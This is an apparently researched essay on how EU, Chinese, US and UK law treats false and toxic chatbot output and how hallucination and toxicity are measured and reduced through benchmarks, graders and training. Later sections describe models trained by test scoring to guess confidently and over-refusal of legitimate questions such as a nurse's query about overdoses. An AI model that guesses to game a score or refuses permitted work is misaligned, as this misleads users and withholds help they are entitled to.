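The amendments also cover cases where someone converts a general chatbot to a high-risk use. A school that turns one into an exam marker takes over the provider's duties, and the original provider must tell it about "known limitations and failure modes". But the original provider does not have to do this if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the school with a duty of accuracy but without the information it needs to meet it.

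Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* puts the maximum fine for breaching provider and deployer duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Duties on general-purpose models

Most chatbots run on what the Act calls a general-purpose AI model, one that can perform a wide range of tasks and fit into many products. Providers of these models have had duties since August 2025. The version of the law on the European Commission's *Article 53* page requires them to document how they trained and tested the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. They must also give companies that build on the model enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations". Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model poses a systemic risk.

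Article 53 does not require the model to be accurate, so a developer whose model regularly invents licensing decisions complies if it documents its tests properly. If the developer had warned the repairs website in those documents that the model often invents facts about private individuals, the website could hardly argue in court that the false answer about Weber was unforeseeable. The article gives Weber no right to see the documents, since only the summary of the training content is public.

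Article 55 adds duties for models with *systemic risk*. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider must test the model, including by trying to make it fail, and assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

The Commission can fine a model provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, it must first find that the provider acted "intentionally or negligently". This gave companies reason to keep records of their precautions even before the power to impose these fines took effect in August 2026, under *Article 113* of the original Act.

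### Whether a hallucination is a systemic risk

If ordinary hallucinations were a systemic risk, the largest providers would have a legal duty to reduce them. The Act's wording gives some support for classifying them this way. *Recital 110*, part of the Act's preamble reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, lists the dissemination of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content" among its examples of systemic risk, and a model's reliability and reach among the factors that influence the risk. Even a small error rate produces a great many false answers across hundreds of millions of conversations, and Wachter and colleagues describe the harm from careless speech as cumulative in this way.

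The Act's definition is narrower, and the preamble can help a court interpret that definition but cannot replace it. According to the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, rights or society, and be able to spread widely through products built on the models. Hallucinations fit the first condition poorly because they hardly depend on advanced capabilities. Small, old models invent facts too, usually more often than new ones.

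For some mistakes, one can reasonably argue that people believe a capable model more readily, so its rarer errors do more damage. *Regulating Hallucination Risks in Large Language Models Across Their Lifecycle* (Xu, 2026) cites an investigation by Angwin, Nelson and Palta in which five major models gave wrong information about elections, including voter ID requirements. If a leading model did this consistently before an election, the effect on democracy could be serious enough to meet the rest of the definition. The provider might still object that a weaker model would have made the same mistake.

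The experts who drafted the relevant part of the Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily use to demonstrate compliance, took the narrow view. In their statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they explain that they assumed only about five to fifteen providers would have these duties. They urged the European Commission to apply the duties only to risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. The Commission likewise describes systemic risks as large-scale harm from the most advanced models, though it also includes other models with an equivalent impact.

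The Code's procedure leaves a small opening. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a provider identifies systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether it is acceptable. If not, the provider adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the four risks that every provider must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
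- loss of control over the model
- offensive cyber capabilities
- harmful manipulation

Hallucination is not on the list, but providers must also look for other risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, using records of serious incidents and near misses. A series of dangerous medical answers could become part of the assessment this way.

The invented suspension of Weber's licence is almost certainly not a systemic risk, and neither is the model's general tendency to make such mistakes. A pattern of false answers that endangers public health or an election could be one, but the provider would have a serious argument that it is not.

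The Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, and the preamble to the 2026 amendments confirms that codes of practice give no presumption of conformity. Signatories accept that suitable measures will often have to match at least the state of the art, which a claimant could cite against a company that fell behind. They also agree that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This partly addresses Ramakrishnan's concern that companies will avoid investigating their own failures, although the Code does not prevent a civil court from considering the facts in a report.

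### A ban with its own standard of care

One rule on harmful output in the 2026 amendments is much more exact. From 2 December 2026 the AI Act bans certain systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that the ban on "nudification" followed a scandal involving Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's xAI.

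The ban covers systems built for this purpose and can also cover general image generators. A provider breaks the law if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The preamble's examples of safeguards are data cleaning, refusal training, filters on prompts and outputs, abuse detection and a way to report misuse. Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood.

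Like a negligence test, this centres on foreseeability and reasonable precautions, but a regulator can apply it before anyone sues. The fine can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, the highest level in the Act. Deployers break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of producing such material, so producing an image by accident does not make them liable under it.

The ban would not cover the reply to the student, because the reply was text. The Act also prohibits AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities in harmful ways. This prohibition might apply to a chatbot that systematically steers distressed teenagers towards self-harm, but probably not to a single cruel answer.

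### Supervision in the EU and the Digital Services Act

Since the amendments, the AI Office supervises any AI system, such as ChatGPT, whose provider also developed the underlying model, except in some areas, including policing and finance. A repairs website that uses another company's model generally remains under national supervision. The AI Office can inspect premises, order a company to keep documents and give access to its systems, and make a company's promises legally binding. It can enforce its decisions with daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. It can also act on a complaint, but a complaint from Weber would fail unless he could name a duty that the company had broken.

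The Digital Services Act (DSA) adds duties for search engines and online platforms. Its strictest rules cover services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated. Their providers must assess the risks of the service every year, take reasonable measures against those risks and pay for an independent audit. The risks include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, minors and users' well-being. The Commission enforces these rules and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

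A chatbot can fall under these rules in two ways, as the European Union recognised in the 2026 amendments. It may itself qualify as a very large platform or search engine, or a company may build it into one, as Google has done with the AI summaries in its search results. In both cases, any examination of the system starts with the DSA's risk assessment, countermeasures and audit. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

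The DSA is a better basis than the AI Act for dealing with widespread hallucinations, because the risks it covers need not be specific to advanced capabilities. In March 2024 the Commission asked Google Search and Bing, among others, how they were reducing the risks of generative AI, giving hallucinations as an example. However, the DSA addresses large-scale effects. It does not require every answer to be correct, and its strictest rules do not apply to the repairs website.

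### China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China, but not to developers whose systems the public cannot use. Providers must take effective measures to make generated content more accurate and reliable. An earlier draft went further and required the content itself to be true and accurate. The Measures also require providers to improve the truth and accuracy of their training data.

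The rules on prohibited content are stricter. Providers may not generate content that incites subversion, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or is violent or obscene. The same clause bans "false and harmful information". A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report the matter. The Cyberspace Administration of China and other authorities can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend a service, and other laws allow fines.

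A technical document from 2024, TC260-003, turned these rules into numbers, and the national standard GB/T 45654-2025 builds on it. The document's main tests of a model's answers are:

| Test | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions covering all the listed risks | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Legitimate questions, many on sensitive subjects | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

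A service can therefore pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000. Unlike the European and American rules described here, the third test limits false refusals. National standards of this type are formally voluntary, but regulators rely on these tests when deciding whether a public chatbot may launch.

Many of the 31 risks the document lists are political, so a true statement about a forbidden subject can count as a failure. The 90% figure is therefore not an accuracy rate. The document lists inaccuracy mainly as a risk in specialised services such as medical information and psychological counselling. The questions a model must refuse come only from the categories on political values and discrimination. Xu concludes that neither China nor the EU has a targeted legal response to hallucinations, and finds the Chinese approach easier to put into practice and the European one broader.

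### The United States

The United States has no general federal law on the accuracy or toxicity of chatbot answers. The clearest duties come from state laws on companion chatbots, systems that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations.

Since January 2026, California's SB 243 has barred operators from offering a companion chatbot without a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The procedure must include referring users at risk to a crisis service. An operator that knows a user is a minor must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

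SB 243 excludes chatbots that a business uses only for customer service, so it would not apply to the repairs website. The study-help chatbot is probably not a companion if it only explains coursework, but it might become one if it remembers the student and presents itself as a friend. The law has little to do with false statements, apart from a duty to disclose that the user is talking to AI. New York has a similar law, which requires a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts. The state's attorney general enforces it and can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

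State attorneys general also enforce general consumer protection law. In December 2025, 42 of them wrote to leading AI companies demanding safeguards against harmful and misleading outputs. They were particularly concerned about "sycophantic and delusional" answers, and asked for safety tests before release, independent audits and a procedure for notifying users who had received harmful output. The letter is not a law, so ignoring it is not in itself illegal. But the attorneys general warned the companies of a specific danger, so the companies would find it difficult to argue later that they could not have foreseen it.

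At the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A company that advertises a chatbot as reliable without evidence could be deceiving its customers, but a wrong answer is not necessarily deceptive. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received such demands too, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). A subpoena collects evidence and does not establish that a company broke the law. If the FTC finds a violation, it usually first orders the company to change the practice,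 and the company can face large fines if it disobeys.

### The United Kingdom

The Online Safety Act 2023 was written mainly for social networks and search engines. In November 2024 Ofcom, the regulator that enforces it, explained how it applies to chatbots. A tool that searches several websites or databases can count as a search service. If users can create chatbots and share them with others, the Act treats the output much like a post on a social network. Services that generate pornography must check users' ages. A chatbot that talks to one user at a time and does not search the web can fall outside all these categories.

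Services covered by the UK's Online Safety Act must assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. Services that children are likely to use must also protect them from legal but harmful material, including content that encourages suicide or self-harm. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

In February 2026 the British government announced that it would close the gap by extending the illegal-content duties to all chatbot providers. This would do little about hallucinations, since most false statements are not crimes. The Act makes it an offence for someone to send a message they know to be false, intending to cause non-trivial harm, but a chatbot has no such knowledge or intention. The answer about Weber would still fall under defamation law.

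### Are the duties on toxic content firmer?

| Regime | False content | Toxic content | Enforcer and maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | "Appropriate" accuracy, declared in the instructions, from December 2027 at the earliest | No separate duty for abusive text | National authorities or AI Office; €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| AI Act, most advanced models | Reduce it if it amounts to a systemic risk | Reduce it if it amounts to a systemic risk | AI Office; €15 million or 3% of turnover |
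| AI Act, sexual deepfake ban | None | "Reasonable and adequate" safeguards | National authorities or AI Office; €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| Digital Services Act, largest services | Assess and reduce large-scale effects | Assess and reduce illegal content and harm to users | European Commission; 6% of turnover |
| China | Effective measures to improve accuracy | Prohibited categories, with numerical tests | Cyberspace Administration and others; suspension, and fines under other laws |
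| California SB 243 | None, apart from disclosing that it is AI | Suicide and self-harm procedure; extra protection for minors | Injured users; actual losses or $1,000 per violation |
| US consumer protection law | No misleading claims about the product | Possible action against unfair practices | FTC and state attorneys general; orders and fines |
| UK Online Safety Act | Very little | Reduce illegal content; protect children | Ofcom; £18 million or 10% of revenue |

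The duties on toxic content are firmer, but only for some kinds. Specific rules cover sexual images, child abuse material and encouragement of suicide, and the EU has attached its highest AI Act fine to the first two. Ordinary insults and much legal but hateful text are subject to hardly any rules outside China.

Some laws, however, cover false outputs better than toxic ones. Article 15 of the EU AI Act will impose a duty of accuracy on high-risk systems, but there is no equivalent duty for abusive replies. American consumer protection law also suits false claims better than abusive replies, because it was written partly to stop deception.

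The difference is partly practical, because an inspector can usually recognise encouragement of self-harm from the conversation itself, whereas someone has to contact the licensing board to discover that the answer about Weber is false. This does not explain why the law requires so little where checking is easy. For example, none of the regimes in the table expressly requires an ordinary chatbot even to check that the documents it cites exist.

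## Testing how often a system is wrong or abusive

Outside China, none of these regimes limits how often a chatbot may be wrong or abusive, so companies mostly choose their own tests, and the choice can greatly change the result. In September 2026 OpenAI published a hallucination figure of 4.2% for its new model, GPT-6 Astra (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*). Within a week Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, reported a figure of 51% for the same model. Artificial Analysis calculated its figure only from hard questions that the model had failed to answer correctly, and neither figure measures how often ChatGPT will give a customer a wrong answer.

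### Building a test

Suppose the company that runs the repairs website wants to test its chatbot before launch. It should take most of its test questions from real use, such as what customers have typed into the site's search box. It should add some that are likely to produce false or abusive answers, including several about electricians who appear in none of its documents. The company also needs to test the whole product, including its own instructions, documents and filters, since the model may behave differently without them.

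The testers should settle the correct answers before they see any replies. For Jonas Weber, that is whatever the licensing board's register shows, and for an electrician who doesn't exist, it is that the chatbot has no information. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked 29 models about his own life, so he could check every detail, but a test about one man's biography covers very little.

Tests should count wrong answers and abstentions separately. One chatbot might answer 80 of 100 questions correctly and get 20 wrong, while another answers 75 correctly, gets 5 wrong and abstains on 20. A test that counts only correct answers will rank the first higher, although most users of a repairs website would be better off with the second.

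The number of questions limits how precise the result can be. If a share p of n independent answers is wrong, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

2 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If a system gets 5% of 200 test questions wrong, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so its true error rate could be anywhere from 2% to 8%. With 3,000 questions, the margin is less than one point.

Asking each question several times shows whether the chatbot is consistent. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a data-analysis test that gives credit for a question only if the model answers it correctly all five times. A model that is right 90% of the time on every question would score only about 59% on such a test (0.9⁵) if its errors are independent.

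### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025 to measure how many factual questions a model can answer correctly and whether it declines to answer the rest. The original test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. The current version, 1.1, has 3,000 because the company removed questions that had become too easy. The company tests models without web search or supplied documents, and instructs them that declining to answer is better than giving a wrong answer.

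An automated system built on GPT-5 drafted the questions in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) from authoritative sources, then revised or discarded those that were too easy or ambiguous. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many correct answers, so the system narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020.

A second model sorts the answers into four grades. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the correct answer is 24.8. An answer of "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is wrong, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as an abstention. The test then reports three figures:

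- **Accuracy** is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions.
- **Hallucination rate** is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it answered partly or not at all.
- **The index** is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It runs from −100 to 100.

For example, a model with an accuracy of 62% and a hallucination rate of 50% fails to answer 38% of the questions correctly. Half of those failures are wrong answers, so it answers 19% of all the questions wrongly. Its index is 62 − 19 = 43.

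Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same index score in September 2026 with a different combination of accuracy and hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured its accuracy at 67.2%, the highest at the time, and its hallucination rate at 72.6%. It therefore answered about 24% of the questions wrongly. It attempted 93.4% of the questions and abstained on the rest.

A model can answer many questions correctly and still be poor at recognising which ones it can't. Developers can improve either ability separately, and sometimes they improve both. For example, GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and its accuracy was four points higher.

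The table combines results from Jackson and colleagues with newer ones, including current scores from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the other figures.

| Model | Version of the test | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | Original, 2025 | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 |
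| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Original, 2025 | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | Original, 2026 | 67% | 73% | 24% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 1.1 | 79% | About 57% | 12% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 1.1 | At most about 66% | 4% | About 4% or less | At most 64 |

The two versions are not directly comparable. But most models score lower on version 1.1, so Claude Fable 5.2's higher index probably reflects a real improvement.

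Three settings of Claude Fable 5.2 hold the top places in the ranking, with scores of 67, 65 and 64, so Gemini 4 Carbon scored at most 64. Since it gave so few wrong answers, it must have answered at most about two thirds of the questions correctly. It abstained or gave only a partial answer on most of the rest.

A model can have a low hallucination rate and still give many wrong answers. Claude 4.5 Haiku's rate is less than half Claude Fable 5.2's, yet Haiku gave nearly twice as many wrong answers, because it could answer far fewer questions correctly and so had many more chances to guess. The third-lowest rate on the current list, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. A model that abstained on every question would have a rate of zero but would be useless.

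The index has its own weakness, because a wrong answer subtracts only as much as a correct answer adds. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version might halve the penalty, but for questions about named tradespeople it should arguably be much larger. If each wrong answer subtracted five points, the model with 62% correct and 19% wrong would score −33, while a more cautious one with 40% correct and 2% wrong would score 30. Under the published formula, the first model scores higher, 43 to 38. A deployer should therefore look at the separate figures for correct and wrong answers and decide how much a wrong answer matters in its own service.

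The test has other limits. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries. GPT-5 wrote the questions, which may favour related models. Some results combine the answers of two models, because a second model answers when the first refuses. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that this happened on 9% of the questions for Claude Fable 5, an earlier release.

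Training on the published questions seems to be less of a problem. Artificial Analysis released only a tenth of the original set, and in version 1.1, 86 models scored on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones.

### Why a closed-book score is not a product's error rate

AA-Omniscience questions are meant to be so hard that only an expert would know the answer. Customers also ask many easy questions, and a product with web search can look up facts the model lacks. But search can also introduce errors, such as when the model misreads a page or relies on a bad one. Claude Fable 5.2's 12% could therefore be higher or lower than the error rate of a product built on it, and only testing the product would show which.

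Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) tests factual accuracy in four parts. The first requires models to answer from memory, the second gives every model the same search tool, the third supplies a document to answer from, and the fourth asks about images. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, errors fell by 55% in the search part but only 35% in the memory part. As of December 2025, no model had reached 70% overall.

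Summarising tests are the best starting point for a company whose chatbot answers from the company's own documents. Vectara, which sells software for detecting hallucinations, gives each model more than 7,700 articles on subjects such as law, medicine and sport, and tells it to summarise each one using only the information in it. A detection program then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and any summary below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. Vectara calculates the hallucination rate only from the articles that a model summarises, so a model could lower its rate by declining the difficult ones. Vectara therefore also publishes an answer rate, which is the share of articles that the model summarises.

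In Vectara's late 2025 results, Gemini 3 Pro hallucinated in 13.6% of its summaries and did not make the top 25. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the best result, 3.3%. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that at about the same time Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on AA-Omniscience, despite a hallucination rate of 88%. The 88% is a share of only the questions it failed to answer correctly, while the 13.6% is a share of all its summaries. Someone choosing a model for the repairs website, which gives the model the licensing board's pages, would learn more from the 13.6% figure.

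Error rates in the summarising test were higher for long and complex articles, so a company with long technical manuals should expect worse results than one with short help pages. The test also checks only whether a summary is faithful to the article, not whether it is factually correct.

A test can leave out the kind of error a user fears. Artificial Analysis runs a test of legal work in which one material hallucination reduces the score for a task to zero. The hallucination check covers contradictions of the supplied documents, invented quotations from them and unsupported claims about the matter. It doesn't cover citations of case law, so it would not have caught the invented opinions in *Mata v. Avianca*.

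### Can an automated grader be trusted?

Having people read thousands of answers for every new model is impractical, so most of these tests use another program to grade them. To check the program, people usually grade a sample of the answers and see how often it agrees with them. Jackson and colleagues compared several models as graders in this way and chose the one closest to human grading, but they don't report how often it agreed with people.

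Monperrus reports that the best AI graders achieved an F1 score of 0.93 at identifying known hallucinations in his biography. F1 combines the share of hallucinations that the grader found with the share of its flags that were correct, and a perfect grader would score 1. A score of 0.93 is good enough to compare models that differ widely, but a difference of one or two points between models could be due to the grader.

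Grading whether a summary is faithful is harder, because people disagree about what a text implies. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), a paper partly by Vectara staff, presents a grader called FaithJudge to address weaknesses in existing detectors. FaithJudge gives the grading model examples of hallucinations that people have already marked, which substantially improved automated grading, according to the paper.

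Better grading can also change the scores of models that have not changed. When Artificial Analysis (2026) updated several of its tests in August, scores rose slightly. Two models can be compared fairly only if the same grader marked both.

### Testing for toxic output

Toxic replies are rare enough in ordinary use that a random sample may contain none. If testers run 1,000 typical conversations and find no toxic reply, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. A service with a million conversations a day could then produce about 3,000 toxic replies. Testers therefore concentrate on difficult conversations, which reveal more failures but do not show how common failures are in normal use.

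OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. An automated grader judged whether each reply met OpenAI's standards for the model's behaviour. An updated version of GPT-5 complied in 91% of cases, up from 77% for the previous version. A reply could also fail by being insufficiently supportive, so the remaining 9% were not necessarily toxic.

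OpenAI also had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 replies to people in serious mental health situations. On suicide and self-harm, they found that the updated GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesirable replies than the older GPT-4o. But the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. An automated grader can hardly be judged more exactly than the clinicians agree, so the improvement is more convincing than the grader's precise figure of 91%. OpenAI wrote the rules and chose the conversations itself.

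OpenAI also acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It later estimated that its newest models behaved reliably more than 95% of the time in a set of long, difficult conversations. A test that sends the study-help chatbot only isolated messages would miss a failure that appears after an hour, so testers need to run whole conversations, including some in which the student becomes steadily more distressed.

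Results in English may not carry over to other languages. Jain and colleagues (*PolygloToxicityPrompts*, 2024) had more than 60 models continue passages of web text in 17 languages. The models tended to produce more toxic text in languages with less training material. Newer models have replaced the models tested, but a company offering its chatbot in Polish or Swahili still has little reason to rely on an English test.

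A toxicity test should also include legitimate questions, such as a nurse's question about overdoses, to measure how often the system refuses them. Refusals can greatly lower a system's score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 56% on a graduate-level science test when refusals counted as failures, and 93% when a second model answered the refused questions.

### What test results can prove in a dispute

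Test results are most clearly useful for showing that a harm was foreseeable. Suppose the repairs website asked its chatbot about 200 electricians before launch, and the chatbot invented disciplinary action against six of them. The website could not then argue that nobody would have expected the answer about Weber. If the website had never tested questions about named people, Weber could argue that it should have, since public test results had long shown that models invent facts. Failing to test would probably not be enough to prove actual malice.

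Test results can also show whether a company was behind its rivals. In November 2025 Claude 4.5 Haiku's hallucination rate was 26% and GPT-5's was 81%, so a claimant could argue that a model that guessed much less was clearly feasible. OpenAI could reply that Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly, compared with 39% for GPT-5, and that such caution would have given customers fewer correct answers. GPT-6 Astra's later results weaken that reply, but a court would have to judge GPT-5 by what was possible when it was on sale.

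Companies' own figures need more scrutiny than independent ones. OpenAI first announced a figure of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, changed it to 2% when it republished the announcement a few hours later, and restored 4.2% the next day. It told Forlini that the changes were meant to give the best estimate of how the available model performs. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, noted that the accompanying technical document did not give the number of test questions, which anyone outside the company would need to calculate a margin of error. Even so, Astra hallucinates considerably less than GPT-5.6 Sol by both OpenAI's figures and those of Artificial Analysis, so it is much better established that Astra improved than by how much.

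A company that wants to rely on its tests later should record the date, model version, settings, questions and grader for each run, and keep all runs, including unfavourable ones. These records may also help a claimant, because they show what the company knew and when. Destroying or withholding them is risky, particularly given the EU's presumption of defect.

Causation is the hardest thing to prove with test results, because an error rate describes thousands of answers and a lawsuit is usually about one. Claimants in American civil cases usually have to show that their claim is "more likely than not" true, so some courts in cases about medicines have required those who rely on statistics alone to show that the drug more than doubled the risk. Similarly, if an extra check catches 70% of invented disciplinary actions in tests, Weber can argue that it would probably have caught the one about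 him. If it catches only 30%, he will need other evidence, such as a record showing that the check catches that particular answer.

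## Training models to be accurate and to admit uncertainty

Test results could help Weber show that a chatbot guesses too often. To show that the developer was careless, he would also have to identify something it could have done to reduce the guessing. Most of the options involve changing how the model learns.

### Why pre-training produces errors

Kalai and colleagues begin their explanation by arguing that writing true statements is harder than recognising them, because a model that writes only true statements must in effect have ruled out all the false ones.

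To make this exact, they use the language model as a classifier. Imagine a list in which half the statements come from error-free training text and half are random, plausible falsehoods. A statement counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold (1 divided by the number of possible falsehoods), and as "invalid" otherwise. The share of statements that this procedure labels wrongly sets a minimum for the share of falsehoods the model will write:

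falsehoods written ≥ 2 × statements mislabelled − V ÷ E − δ

V is the number of valid statements and E the number of possible false ones. V ÷ E is tiny for birthdays, since each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from those of the training text. Pre-training pushes δ towards zero, and statisticians call a model *calibrated* when δ is small. If both terms are negligible and the procedure mislabels 10% of statements, at least 20% of what the model writes will be false.

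Facts that follow no pattern are the hardest to label, especially if the training text rarely mentions them. Kalai and colleagues adapt a method from Alan Turing, who used the share of items that appeared exactly once in a sample to estimate how much of the population the sample had missed. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has only been pre-trained would be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get capital cities wrong because the text mentions them so often, but a local electrician's licence may be recorded on a single page, which makes errors about it more likely.

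Some errors have causes other than rarity. Models also invent book and article references, although most publications are mentioned in many places. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, suggest that this happens because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" partly because models receive words in chunks, such as "D" and "EEP", instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts them correctly.

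The theory explains little about errors that a model copies. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version, in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), treats whatever the source documents contain as "fact". Under that definition, a lie about Weber would count as a fact if many websites had repeated it.

### Why scoring rewards guessing

Later training could correct many of these errors, but developers choose between models largely by their test scores. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On such tests, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, compared with zero for "I don't know". The tenth test, WildBench, may give "I don't know" less credit than an answer containing a hallucination.

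On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while its GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly and abstained on the rest. If only accuracy counts, o4-mini ranks higher, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. Under OpenAI's published policy, a wrong answer is worse than no answer.

The remedy is to subtract points for mistakes. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t ÷ (1 − t) points, where t is the confidence the tester wants before the model answers. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is:

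p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

The expected score is above zero only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2.) A model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2), while one that is 70% sure loses 0.2 (0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2). For t = 0.9, the penalty rises to 9 points.

Exam boards have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues build on this by proposing that each question state the penalty, and that the main tests for language models use it, since developers pay less attention to separate hallucination tests.

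They tried this on four models in February 2026, using the SimpleQA questions. They also added a check in which the model answers twice and abstains if its two answers disagree. The table gives the results when the questions did not mention a penalty. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Correct, without and with the check | Wrong, without and with the check |
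|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the four models, but it would have lowered all four in a ranking by accuracy. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the check raised every model's score. The check requires no retraining, but the model must run three times instead of once, which a court could count as part of the burden of taking precautions.

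Telling the models the penalty for a mistake did not make them cautious enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero when 3 or 9 points were deducted for a mistake, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. A deployer therefore can't rely on an instruction such as "answer only if you are 90% sure".

This account comes mostly from researchers who worked at OpenAI, and they place much of the blame on how the industry tests models. But developers decide which scores to pursue and advertise. A company that trained its model to guess because of bad tests has a weak excuse, as the tugboat owners did when they relied on common practice.

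### Training methods, from data to abstention

Wachter and colleagues recommend that developers extensively curate and label training data, and train models further on authoritative sources. They warn that adding more data may make a model more convincing without making it more reliable. Curation reduces copied errors but can't eliminate invented ones, which Kalai and colleagues prove can occur even when the training text is perfect. They also cite work by Gekhman and colleagues in which teaching a model new facts late in training reduced hallucinations at first but later increased them.

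The next method is to reward the model for answers that human raters prefer. This has reduced some errors, such as repeating common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. However, raters tend to find assertive answers more believable, and *TIAR* (2026) says that the resulting answers sound confident but are less accurate. Raters can also teach a model to abstain by marking "I don't know" as better than an invented answer, but *KARL* (2026) notes that this requires many carefully prepared examples.

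When a question has a known answer, a program can replace the raters and reward the model for being right. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, training recreates the exam problem. *KARL* reports that this reward tends to make models more confident and less likely to abstain. A single score also can't separate the true parts of a long answer from the false ones. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) describes methods that split an answer into statements and check each one, or that reward individual steps. Such a method could reward a reply about Weber for his correct address and penalize it for the invented suspension.

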